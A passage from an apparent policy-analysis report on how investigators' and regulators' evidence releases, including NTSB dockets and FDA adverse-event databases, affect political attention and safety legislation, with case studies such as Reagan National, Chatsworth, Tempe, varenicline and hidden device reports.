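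The Army also released its findings late. It finished its investigation in May 2026 but withheld the report until 8 October, when the families of the jet's passengers, who had received a copy, made it public and the Army then released it too. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) describes how senators used the report within a day. The Army's lead investigator had recommended ADS-B In receivers for all flights over dense urban areas, which was close to what the Senate wanted and the military had resisted. The report was valuable because this recommendation came from the Army, which made the Senate's version harder to oppose, even though the crash and the possible remedy were already widely known.

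It is harder to say whether the document's release broke the deadlock. The negotiators announced a deal on civilian aircraft on 17 November, but Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, noted that the military provisions were still open. According to Senator Jerry Moran, the two sides had also been making progress over the summer. They would have had to start again if they failed to pass a bill by the end of the session, and that deadline alone could have led to the deal.

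The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement among four committees on 7 December, more than 22 months after the crash. The text requires ADS-B In, narrows the military's exceptions and orders safety reviews of airspace around airports across the country. The bill was not yet law. The restrictions around the airport, which needed no act of Congress, were still in force. Ryan's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* (2026) reports that the Army postponed resuming helicopter training flights there from December to January after lawmakers and the NTSB objected.

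The NTSB told the FAA in February 2008, about seventeen years before the two aircraft collided, that leaving ADS-B In out of its planned rules was a mistake. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to start writing a requirement for ADS-B In, but it repealed the order in 2018, before the agency had issued anything. The NTSB proposed a requirement again in 2021, for air tours and small charter operators, and the FAA turned it down.

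Much of the public argument was about the Black Hawk not broadcasting its position, which the NTSB concluded had not contributed to the accident, since radar was tracking the helicopter anyway and the jet had no equipment to receive a broadcast. The evidence was stronger for putting alerting equipment in the jet. In a simulation, a system based on ADS-B warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, while the real crew had about 20 seconds of warning. There are decent reasons to narrow the military's exceptions to the broadcast requirement, because the equipment works best when every aircraft broadcasts, but the NTSB's evidence supports that as a general precaution, not as a change that would have prevented this accident by itself.

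### Chatsworth and the law that came before the evidence

On 12 September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died. The engineer, who also died, had been texting on duty. Positive train control would very probably have prevented the collision. The system tracks a train's position and speed and applies the brakes if the engineer is about to run a stop signal or take a curve too fast.

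The NTSB had been recommending similar technology since a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, and included the technology in its first "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements in 1990. Railways objected to the cost of billions of dollars, and for almost forty years Congress did not require them to install it everywhere it was needed.

President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October 2008, 34 days after Chatsworth. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous cargoes. The NTSB held its hearing on the accident in March 2009 and adopted a final report in January 2010. Congress could therefore have drawn little from the investigation beyond what investigators had said in the first weeks, when they confirmed that the engineer had been texting.

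Congress could move this fast partly because both chambers had already passed versions of a rail safety bill before the crash. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was ready, the politics were nearly ready, and the collision supplied the problem. Late NTSB reports also helped. Legislators knew within days which technology to demand because investigators had recommended it for decades in reports on similar accidents. Although each report came out too late to benefit from the attention to its own crash, all of them were available when the next crash happened.

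Most railways were far from ready to meet the law's deadline at the end of 2015. In May of that year, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people, on a stretch where the required system was not yet working. Congress still extended the deadline that October, to 2018 and in some cases to 2020. The railways finished at the end of 2020, twelve years after Chatsworth. This looks a lot like the third stage of Downs's cycle, when people find out what the solution costs, although Congress kept the mandate and changed only the deadline.

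### What the Tempe docket added

Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018 when a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed her. Uber immediately stopped testing on public roads, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. In May, the NTSB disclosed in a preliminary report that the car had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and that Uber had set automatic emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving.

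The NTSB opened the docket on 5 November 2019, 597 days after the crash, and its contents made Uber look considerably worse. The software could not recognise someone as a pedestrian unless that person was near a crosswalk. It kept changing its classification of Herzberg, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The docket also showed 37 earlier crashes involving Uber's test vehicles, though in most another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

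News organisations around the world reported that the car had not been designed to expect jaywalkers. This was about as strong a new detail as a docket can offer, because it was shocking, easy to understand and involved a named company. The board met two weeks later and found that the immediate cause was the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's oversight. On 20 November a Senate committee questioned the heads of the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, about self-driving cars.

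Little legal change followed. Congress passed no statute on self-driving cars in the next two years, the period Birkland used to trace an event's effects. Uber had already resumed limited testing in December 2018 with different software and two people in each car, so it could describe the worst findings as faults it had fixed.

The best candidate for a delayed effect is NHTSA's order of June 2021, which required companies to report crashes involving self-driving systems and advanced driver assistance, but its connection to the docket is weak. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make developers submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, not to make them report crashes afterwards. The NTSB had already asked for compulsory crash reporting in 2017, before the Tempe crash, in its report on a Tesla driver's death near Williston, Florida. By June 2021 NHTSA had also opened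 about thirty special investigations into Tesla crashes, and a new administration had taken office in January.

The Tempe crash probably helped make voluntary reporting look inadequate. It was the first time a self-driving test car had killed a pedestrian, and regulators everywhere knew about it. But they already knew this in March 2018, and it is hard to find anything in the 2021 order that depended on a fact from the 2019 docket.

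### How fast attention fades

Public interest in air crashes fades much faster than the NTSB can investigate them. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and biases of online attention*, measured how often people viewed Wikipedia's articles on aircraft accidents. Interest dropped steeply within about a week. Crashes that killed hundreds could draw more readers at first than those that killed a few, but interest faded at much the same rate.

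| Crash | An early official response | Hearing or docket |
|---|---|---|
| Chatsworth, 2008 | Federal law, day 34 | Hearing, day 172 |
| Tempe, 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's tests, day 8 | Docket, day 597 |
| Reagan National, 2025 | FAA removes the route section, day 44 | Hearing and evidence, day 182 |

If the Wikipedia figures are a fair guide, a docket that opens after six months is late by a factor of about twenty-five. One that opened after three months would also miss most of the public's interest. Shortening the investigation somewhat would therefore gain little attention and make the NTSB's findings somewhat less accurate. A preliminary report after a month, or an urgent recommendation, is more likely to come out while people are still interested.

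Page views are only a rough measure of political attention, however. Few people who read about a crash on Wikipedia will ever write to a senator, and those who do may keep campaigning for years. The families of those who died near Reagan National were still holding events at the Capitol in November 2026. They had organised the demonstration at which the senators announced their deal, and they were the first to distribute the Army's report. Committee chairs also keep working on bills long after newspapers have stopped covering a crash. DeLeo's point that figures need organised interests behind them seems to apply equally to crash evidence.

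Attention can also return without a release of evidence. The same three researchers, with Anders Mollgaard, reported in *The memory remains* (2017) that a new air crash sends many readers to articles about older ones, and that on average these older crashes drew more of this traffic than the new crash itself. So an old docket may get readers when a similar accident happens, as the NTSB's reports on train collisions did in 2008.

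### How often recommendations are adopted

The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its safety recommendations. That rate is remarkable for an agency that cannot order anyone to act, and it is probably the best evidence that slow, careful investigation changes practice. Most of these changes, such as a manufacturer revising a manual or an airline altering its training, never become a political issue, and the press has no reason to mention them.

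The percentage is less helpful for judging how quickly or fully the NTSB's large, expensive recommendations are carried out, because a minor change to a checklist and a national requirement for new equipment each count as one recommendation, and the second may take decades. Positive train control eventually became a success, but many people died in preventable accidents first.

The final report on the Reagan National collision describes one recommendation that the FAA exceeded and one that it did not follow. The FAA went further than the NTSB had asked in closing the section of Route 4, and the NTSB marked that recommendation as exceeded after 52 days. In 2016 the NTSB had asked the FAA and three companies that run control towers to use two fatal midair collisions from the previous year as examples in controller training. All three companies did so by 2019. The FAA preferred its own general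 training, and in 2023 the NTSB recorded the FAA's response as unacceptable. After the 2025 crash, none of the Reagan National controllers whom investigators interviewed knew the term for the kind of training the FAA said it had given.

### Revived attention or a ready remedy

A late release may revive fading attention to a crash. The Tempe docket offers some support for this, since it put the crash back in the news after a year and a half, and a Senate hearing followed within weeks. The Army's report on the Reagan National collision is better evidence, because senators immediately used it in an ongoing negotiation. Both accidents were already famous, however, and none of these cases clearly shows a release making legislators take up a hazard they had been ignoring.

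The other reading, that the crash draws the attention and investigators propose what to do with it, fits better. Chatsworth matches it almost exactly, because Congress already had a remedy and a bill and passed a law before the new evidence came out. ADS-B In had likewise been repeatedly recommended and refused before the Reagan National collision. Even the closure of Route 4, the fastest response to a disclosure, followed an accident that had left the FAA little choice but to restrict flights there.

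Who releases evidence, and when, can matter even before the final vote, so evidence is more than the store of remedies that the second reading describes. The Army's report mattered because the Army wrote it and because the talks were still going on. A late document can change the bargaining position of people already fighting over a bill, and this may be the most useful thing it does after the first few weeks.

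By 2024, a working group of helicopter operators and controllers had proposed changes to Route 4, but the FAA had not adopted them. If the FAA had published the total of 15,214 encounters that year, before anyone had died, with a map showing where they clustered, the group's argument might have been much harder to dismiss. But the response might just as easily have been that the pilots could see each other and that the airport's rate of collision warnings was below the national average.

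## How the FDA's public database works and what researchers learn from it

The FDA publishes reports of suspected harm from medical products before anyone has established what caused the harm, and often before anyone has tried. The NTSB, by contrast, spends months checking the facts of an accident before it makes the file public. The FDA receives about 6 million reports a year, too many to investigate each one that way. Outsiders can search the reports for patterns without waiting for the regulator to notice them, but the claims are unchecked, and it is easy to find patterns that are not real.

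Until recently, the FDA kept these reports in separate systems. The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) held reports on drugs and on biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms or their cells. The Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE) covers medical devices, from glucose monitors to heart implants. In 2026 the FDA began merging these and other systems into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS).

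### From a bad reaction to a public record

If someone develops liver failure soon after starting a new drug, the patient or the doctor can report it to the FDA or the drug's maker. In most cases neither has to, and many never do. But once the company hears of the case, federal rules require it to report the reaction within 15 days if it is both serious and not listed on the drug's label. The company must also report other reactions, but can do so in periodic batches.

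Device makers have 30 days to report to the FDA after learning that a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. The limit falls to five working days when the public needs protection from a substantial risk, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. Importers and some health facilities must report too. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, manufacturers file more than 95 percent of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, so the public record of a device's failures usually comes from the company that sold it.

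Each report combines a description of what happened with standard codes. A device report has one set of codes for what went wrong with the product, such as a battery that ran down early, and another for what happened to the patient. For drugs, coders choose terms from an international medical dictionary, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same reaction. The codes limit what outsiders can count later. For example, *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the names and codes for medical devices do not show which ones use AI, so the researchers had to screen many of the reports by hand.

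Before publishing a device report, the FDA removes the identities of the person who reported the event and the hospital or clinic where it happened. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, staff replace trade secrets and personal details with a code for the legal exemption that applies. They usually leave in the patient's age, sex, weight and race. A neighbour or colleague who already knew about a bad operation might well recognise the patient from these details, particularly as the record can also include the date of the event and the reporter's state.

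The FDA's public device records give the brand, the model and lot numbers, and the manufacturer's name, address and contact person. But federal rules protect companies by letting them file a report and still deny that their product caused the harm. Similarly, nobody can use an NTSB report against the parties to the investigation in a suit for damages. Both agencies can name companies partly because the law limits how far a published record counts as an admission.

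The FDA publishes less detail about drug events than about device events. MAUDE, the device database, includes redacted written accounts of events. The research files for drugs mostly contain coded fields, such as the patient's characteristics, the drug, the reaction and the outcome. Getting an individual case report requires sending the FDA a freedom-of-information request that quotes the case number.

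### How long the public waits

For years the FDA released drug reports once a quarter. On 22 August 2025 it announced that it would publish them daily, as HealthDay's *FDA now providing daily updates on adverse events* (2025) reported. On 11 March 2026 it launched AEMS to replace seven databases. At launch, AEMS included reports on drugs, biologics, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. The FDA promised to add reports on medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May.

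The device reports appear not to have moved to AEMS by that date. In July, *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly. Late that month, FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the page where the agency posts device reports for download, still said the data would move to AEMS sometime in 2026. It is not clear whether the food and tobacco reports moved on time.

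The FDA now publishes reports daily, so someone who looks up a single drug can see a report soon after the agency processes it. Researchers who need the whole dataset still depend on quarterly files. The FDA posted the file for January to March 2026 on 28 April, so a report that arrived on 1 January took 117 days to reach these researchers, and one that arrived on 31 March took 28.

For devices, the time the law allows for filing and the wait for the monthly update both delay publication. If a manufacturer learns of an injury on 2 March and files on 1 April, the last permitted day, the report will appear in the May update, about two months after the company learned of the injury. By Birkland's test of simultaneous discovery, this is still much better than the NTSB's docket, because the public finds out not long after the regulator does. But one report among millions is hardly an event in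 Birkland's sense, even if it is published quickly.

Some people think the FDA has moved too fast. In *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA associate commissioner Peter Pitts said that people would draw wrong conclusions from raw data that FDA staff had not vetted, and that "adverse event reporting should not be a crowdsourcing proposition." *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, said it was unclear how, or whether, anyone would verify reports published in real time. These worries are reasonable, but the quarterly releases also contained unverified reports. Daily publication mainly means that the FDA has less time to notice a problem and decide what to say about it before the public can see the reports.

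The law firm Morgan Lewis warned clients in *Adverse Events Centralized* that AEMS, which can draw charts and compare products, would make it easier for consumers, advocacy groups and plaintiffs' lawyers to do their own analyses. In DeLeo's account, the political force of numbers depends on these intermediaries.

### Why a count of reports is not a measure of risk

An adverse-event report records someone's suspicion that a product caused harm. A patient whose liver failed after taking a drug may also have had hepatitis or been taking three other drugs. The FDA does not confirm that the product caused the harm before it publishes the report, and often the report doesn't contain enough information for anyone to confirm it.

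Even if every suspicion were correct, a reader could not work out how common the harm is, because the database does not include the number of people who used the product. Forty cases of liver failure among 20,000 users is one in 500, which might be enough to take a drug off the market, while forty cases among 2 million users is one in 50,000. The database also lacks the cases that nobody reported. If doctors reported only a tenth of all cases, the true number would be 400.

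*Communicating dermatologic drug safety* (2026) shows how little can be learned from a total alone. By the end of June 2026, AEMS had 4,793 reports on dapsone, a drug for leprosy and some skin diseases, while the British equivalent had 699. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, and the two systems collect reports in different ways, so the totals presumably don't mean that dapsone is seven times as dangerous in the United States.

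Researchers sometimes try to fix this by finding the number of users elsewhere, but that doesn't solve the problem of who reports. Implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm, have a wire that runs either through a vein or just under the skin, and both types can give unneeded shocks. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* discusses an attempt to divide MAUDE reports of such shocks by the number of devices distributed. The rate was 3.5 percent for devices with a wire under the skin and 0.2 percent for those with a wire through a vein, yet a clinical trial and large registries had found comparable rates for the two types. The likely explanation is that doctors were less used to the devices with a wire under the skin, so they reported problems they would have handled themselves with the older type.

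The FDA warns against using device reports to calculate rates of harm, track changes in those rates or compare devices. Those are almost exactly the comparisons that moved politicians in the study by Kristensen and colleagues, so the database is seriously limited as a political indicator. The FDA's files contain about 863,000 device records for 2015 and 2.9 million for 2025. The increase could come from more harm, wider use of devices or more diligent reporting, and the files alone cannot show which. One event can also produce four records if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and a volunteer all report it.

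### The reporting odds ratio

Researchers do not know how many people took a drug, so they compare its reports with those on other drugs. If liver failure makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug, the drug may be causing it. This method is called disproportionality analysis, and one of its standard measures is the reporting odds ratio.

The calculation needs four counts. Here is an invented example with 500,000 reports:

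| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 497,000 |

Liver failure appears in 4 percent of the reports on this drug and in about 0.4 percent of the reports on all the others. The reporting odds ratio is the odds of liver failure among the drug's reports, a/b, divided by the odds among the rest, c/d. That simplifies to ad/bc:

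(40 × 497,000) / (960 × 2,000) = 10.4

A ratio of 1 would mean that liver failure was no more common in the drug's reports than in the others. Because 40 reports is a small number, researchers also calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for chance. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and convert back. Here the interval runs from 7.5 to 14.2. A common rule is to flag a drug and reaction for study if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, which this pair meets.

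The ratio describes the mix of reports, which can change when the risk hasn't, so a ratio of 10.4 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. Suppose a newspaper story about the drug and liver failure prompts doctors to report cases they had not bothered to report before, which doubles a from 40 to 80. The ratio rises to 20.7, although the drug harms as many people as before. Researchers call this stimulated reporting.

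| What happens | a | c | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original counts | 40 | 2,000 | 10.4 | 7.5–14.2 |
| Publicity doubles the drug's liver-failure reports | 80 | 2,000 | 20.7 | 16.4–26.1 |
| Publicity doubles liver-failure reports on other drugs | 40 | 4,000 | 5.2 | 3.8–7.1 |

The confidence interval does not correct for this. The interval after the newspaper story does not overlap with the original one, so a researcher who compared the two periods might conclude that the drug had become more dangerous. Publicity about other drugs halves the ratio for this drug, because it makes liver failure look more common across the database.

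The ratio can mislead even without publicity. People who take a drug for liver disease will have more liver failure than people who take hay fever tablets, even if the drug doesn't cause any. And if a doctor and a company report the same case separately, it may count twice. The standard precaution, described in *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports*, is to keep only the latest version of each numbered case, but this will miss duplicates with different numbers.

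This matters for agenda-setting because press coverage can create some of the evidence that seems to justify it. If a story about a drug prompts many new reports, journalists can cite the increase in the next story. A careful reader would look first at the reports submitted before the first story.

### The FDA's own list of suspicions

Since 2007 the law has also required the FDA to publish a quarterly list of the potential problems it has noticed in the drug data. According to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, staff regularly examine the database and enter any possible new risk they see in a tracking system. The next list names the product and the suspected risk, and the FDA later adds what it decided to do.

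The 2007 act required the FDA to screen the data every two weeks. In 2016, Congress dropped the fixed interval but required the agency to publish its criteria for posting a signal. Each signal appears as a new entry only once, in the quarter when staff first identify it. An entry means the FDA is looking into a risk but has not yet concluded that the risk is real. The agency does not advise patients on whether to keep taking a listed medicine, and it refers those with questions to their health care provider.

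The list is a compromise between publishing every report and waiting until the FDA reaches a conclusion. It is short enough for a reporter to read in one sitting, and someone with medical training has already removed most of the uninformative reports. It also names the product, which California's report on AI incidents will not do. But readers see only what the FDA chose to follow up, and the list doesn't cover medical devices.

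Dhodapkar and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, checked what became of the 603 signals that the FDA reported from 2008 to 2019, typically about 48 a year. By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 413 (68.5 percent). It took regulatory action on 322 of these (78 percent) and decided that the other 91 needed none. Nearly all the actions included a change to the drug's label, and 59 of the resolved signals led to a public warning or other announcement.

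The 78 percent success rate, which seems high for data this poor, covers only signals that FDA staff had already picked out as worth evaluating. It doesn't show how often a pattern that an outsider finds in the raw reports will turn out to matter. A label change is also a fairly minor step. The agency can add a sentence about a possible risk without being certain of it, and it probably should.

The team then looked for independent support. They found 1,712 publications relevant to the 82 signals from 2014 and 2015, but 70 percent of these described single patients or small groups. Of the 57 resolved signals with relevant research, 17 had at least one study that supported the FDA's action (30 percent, which the team rounds up to a third). The FDA's Sentinel system, which searches insurance and medical records for signs of harm, had published relevant assessments for only four of the signals,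 and none supported the FDA's decision.

Lack of support does not show that the FDA was wrong, since a study of ordinary size may miss a rare reaction. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the agency either relied on unpublished evidence or should have investigated more thoroughly. Outsiders cannot tell which, because even in this relatively open system the FDA publishes the reports but leaves out much of its reasoning.

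### Late and vague reports from manufacturers

The FDA can publish a report only after somebody files it. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined 4.4 million device reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report.

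Manufacturers filed 71 percent of the reports within 30 days. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the press release for the study, counts more than 1.2 million as late, but more than half of those had missing or invalid dates, so some may have been on time. About 600,000 were demonstrably late, or 16 percent of the reports with usable dates. Two-thirds of these took more than six months. They included 1,004 reports of deaths.

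The 16 percent figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted anything filed within 30 days as on time, including urgent reports due in five working days. Reports on the highest-risk class of devices were late more often (22.4 percent) than those on the lowest-risk class (6.9 percent). A regulator that publishes daily can get reports to the public a few weeks sooner at most, which helps little if the company waited half a year to file.

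The study gives only weak evidence that publicity makes companies file late or say little. Companies cannot legally refuse to file, but one that expects to be named in a public database has a reason to do either. However, three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, while all the device makers faced the same publicity. That looks more like bad practice at a few firms than a general loss of candour, though Everhart and colleagues could not establish anyone's motives.

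Some device reports are vague because they cover many events at once. Starting in 1997, an FDA programme let manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets on certain devices instead of individual reports, and the FDA kept these out of MAUDE. Companies used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017, according to records the agency gave KFF Health News. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and posted the old files. It still openly lets makers of some lower-risk devices summarise malfunctions every quarter, under rules it finalised in August 2024 (RAPS, 2024).

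Manufacturers still file summary reports, however. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a new study in *The BMJ* that found manufacturers increasingly relied on them, partly through exemptions the FDA never announced. In 57 percent of the summary reports, the manufacturer said it had identified no problem with the device or its use. In 38 percent, it chose a code for insufficient information. In 11 percent, it wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from anyone counting. A report could have more than one of these faults.

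The 12,000 missing events are a small error next to more than 2 million device reports a year. The empty codes are worse, because researchers can correct a miscount but can't recover a description that nobody wrote down. These gaps are some of the best evidence on how reporting incidents as totals affects the data. A company that combines a hundred events into one record no longer has to say what went wrong in each.

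### Papers that anyone can write

The data and some of the software for analysing them are free, and a researcher can calculate a reporting odds ratio without patients or a laboratory. Medical journals publish many papers that do little more than this. Some of their findings are bound to be due to chance. If someone tests one drug against 1,000 reactions that it does not cause, about 25 of them will have a 95 percent interval entirely above 1. The database covers thousands of drugs, so chance alone can produce a very large number of publishable false alarms.

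*Signal Detection of Adverse Events Associated with Four Dihydropyridine Calcium Channel Blockers* (2026) is fairly typical. It reports that amlodipine, a very common blood pressure drug, is statistically associated with suicide and attempted suicide. The drug might have a real psychiatric effect, but people also sometimes overdose on whatever medicine they have at home, and in those cases amlodipine would be the method rather than the cause. Researchers might be able to tell these explanations apart by reading the case reports, but not from four counts in a table.

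Papers of this kind usually state their limits near the end. *Comparison of the safety profiles for pirfenidone and nintedanib*, a study of two drugs for lung scarring, states that its method cannot prove causation and that its software does not account for dose. It still concludes that doctors and regulators should pay more attention to the signals it found. A journalist who reads only the abstract could easily mistake such a signal for a discovery.

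Researchers get more from the database when they use it to learn how a product fails and use other data to learn how often. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* (2026) examined the written accounts in MAUDE of a treatment that lowers blood pressure by damaging nerves near the kidneys. Most of the reported problems concerned blood vessels or the device itself. The researchers declined to calculate a complication rate or to say which manufacturer's device was safer, because they did not know how many procedures doctors had performed with each.

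## How FDA reports have become public issues

Very few of the reports the FDA receives end up in a newspaper. When some do, an intermediary such as a journalist or safety group has usually found a pattern in the records, tied it to a named product, found patients who say it harmed them, and picked a day to publish. The database helps with only the first two steps. With the anti-smoking drug varenicline, a small nonprofit had completed enough of these steps to get a federal agency to act within a day.

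### Varenicline and the pilots

Pfizer began selling varenicline in the United States in 2006 under the name Chantix. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a drug safety nonprofit, was following the FDA's quarterly data. According to In Vivo Blog (2008), the ISMP first noticed varenicline in the last quarter of 2006, as one of a few drugs with at least 100 reports of serious injury. By the second quarter of 2007 it ranked third among all drugs, and by the fourth quarter it had more reports of serious harm than any other drug in the country.

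Besides a ranking, the study that the ISMP published on 21 May 2008 identified 173 serious accidents and injuries, including 28 road accidents, as the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills reported. These made the study more newsworthy than a ranking alone would have been. Until then, the public had worried that the drug might make smokers depressed or suicidal. The accident reports suggested that it might also cause drivers to black out.

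The same day, the FAA barred pilots and air traffic controllers from taking varenicline. Its spokesman said the study had prompted the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA bans anti-smoking drug*. The FAA knew of about 150 pilots and 30 controllers who used the drug, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Bans Chantix Anti-Smoking Aid for Pilots, Controllers* (2008). Wolfe (2008), of the campaign group Public Citizen, also used the study that day to accuse Pfizer and the FDA of responding inadequately, in *New Study Highlights Dangers of Anti-Smoking Drug Chantix*.

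The FDA had issued an alert about psychiatric side effects in February, before the ISMP study, and AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, linked the ban to that alert. But the FAA had allowed varenicline since the previous summer and kept allowing it for three months after the alert, so the study probably prompted the ban. The FAA had presumably seen the study in advance, since agencies rarely read a study and act on it in one day. The decision was also easy, because the ban affected few people, cost the airlines almost nothing and needed nobody else's consent. By contrast, the FAA had resisted the much more expensive ADS-B In for years. The federal truck safety regulator soon advised medical examiners not to approve varenicline users for commercial driving licences, according to Medical Economics.

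The evidence was weaker than the response suggested. In Vivo Blog questioned at the time whether varenicline belonged at the top of the list, because publicity about its psychiatric effects could have prompted many of the reports. Publicity can't be the whole explanation, since the drug already ranked third before the FDA began investigating those effects. But Pfizer also reasonably pointed out that more than 5.5 million Americans had taken the drug. People who quit smoking often become irritable or depressed even without taking a drug, and a doctor's report cannot establish whether the drug or quitting caused the symptoms.

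In 2009 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to Chantix (varenicline). The warning, reproduced in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *New Heart-Risk Safety Warning for Varenicline (CHANTIX)* (2011), covered depression, hostility and suicide. The evidence about the drug then seemed to get worse. In July 2010 the agency learned that Pfizer had failed to properly submit 26,000 reports, including 150 of completed suicides, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Chantix Citizen Petition*, which asked the FDA to update the warnings.

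Studies with a comparison group, however, found no clear increase in psychiatric harm from varenicline. The FDA's *Safety review update of Chantix (varenicline) and risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (2011) discussed two FDA-sponsored studies, neither of which found more psychiatric hospital admissions among people taking varenicline than among people using nicotine replacement. EAGLES, a trial that the FDA had required, provided stronger evidence in 2016. The trial randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers to varenicline, another drug, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Among those with a history of mental illness, 6.5 percent of the varenicline group had a moderate or severe psychiatric event, compared with 4.9 percent of the placebo group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among those without such a history, the rates were 1.3 percent on varenicline and 2.4 percent on placebo.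 The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016.

A safety group and the regulator had pushed a warning, based on a published pattern, that the best evidence did not support. That mistake probably hurt people. The National Center for Health Research reported that patients' use of varenicline had fallen 73 percent since 2008 and accepted that safety concerns had contributed. Some people who avoided the drug presumably kept smoking, which is much more dangerous, though nobody knows how many.

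The FAA's ban is easier to defend than the boxed warning. The EAGLES trial studied mood and behaviour, so it provides little evidence about whether a pilot might lose consciousness, and in 2015 the FDA added a warning about rare seizures to the drug's label. A pilot can also try another way to quit, but the same caution does much more harm to a smoker who has already failed with the alternatives.

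### Device reports that stayed out of view

Until 2019, an FDA programme let some device makers file spreadsheets instead of individual public reports. The agency had a fair reason for wanting summaries. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who worked on the programme, told KFF Health News for *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that about 15 staff had to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. Spreadsheets let them look for new problems or sudden increases. However, this doesn't explain why the FDA kept the contents from doctors.

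After seeing a surgical stapler lock up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched the FDA's public database and found nothing about the problem. Surgical staplers cut and seal tissue, and a failure can cause heavy bleeding. In a survey of leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into a database hidden from the public.

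The programme was more obscure than secret. In 2004 S. Lori Brown, then or formerly at the FDA, described it in a surgical journal and counted more than 5,100 stapler reports from its first 28 months. According to Shuren's *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, from 2017 manufacturers also had to file a "companion" report in the public database giving the total number of events for the quarter. Yet when journalists asked in 2019, Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner until 2017, had never heard of the programme. Neither had the experts at ECRI, a nonprofit that advises hospitals on device risks.

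The companion reports are fairly good evidence that a total can be public for two years without much effect, even with the manufacturer's name on it. However, they were mixed in with many individual reports, and a summary that an agency published separately would be easier to find.

Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, exposed the programme in March 2019, reporting that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden database since 2016. The story named staplers and their makers and described patients such as Mark Levering, who needed 22 minutes of CPR after what his surgeon said was a stapler misfire during a liver operation. The surgeon, hospital and manufacturer denied wrongdoing in the family's lawsuit. The FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, promised in a tweet to make the data public. In June the agency revoked the remaining 13 of the 108 exemptions it had granted to manufacturers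 and posted the records from 1999 onwards.

KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database* reported a total of 5.7 million incidents, while MedTech Dive reported the FDA's figure of more than six million. Some companies had used the same report number for several events, and the journalists generally counted each number once, which may explain part of the difference.

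| Device | Previously hidden reports | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million | The FDA said the number was no surprise, because so many people use them |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million | FDA staff began a closer review |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 | Lawsuits against one maker cited its use of hidden reports |
| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 | An FDA safety review and stricter regulation |

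Surgical staplers drew the strongest response, although glucose meters had about 36 times as many hidden reports. A stapler that fails during an operation makes a much more dramatic story than a meter that loses power, and journalists had already found the patients and the surgeon for the stapler story.

The FDA began reviewing stapler safety soon after the March story, and in May an advisory panel recommended moving the devices to a higher-risk class. The FDA did not release the old records until June, so they cannot have prompted the review. The pressure on the agency came from the story and its comparison of 84 public reports with nearly 10,000 hidden ones. The FDA finished reclassifying staplers in October 2021, more than two and a half years after the story.

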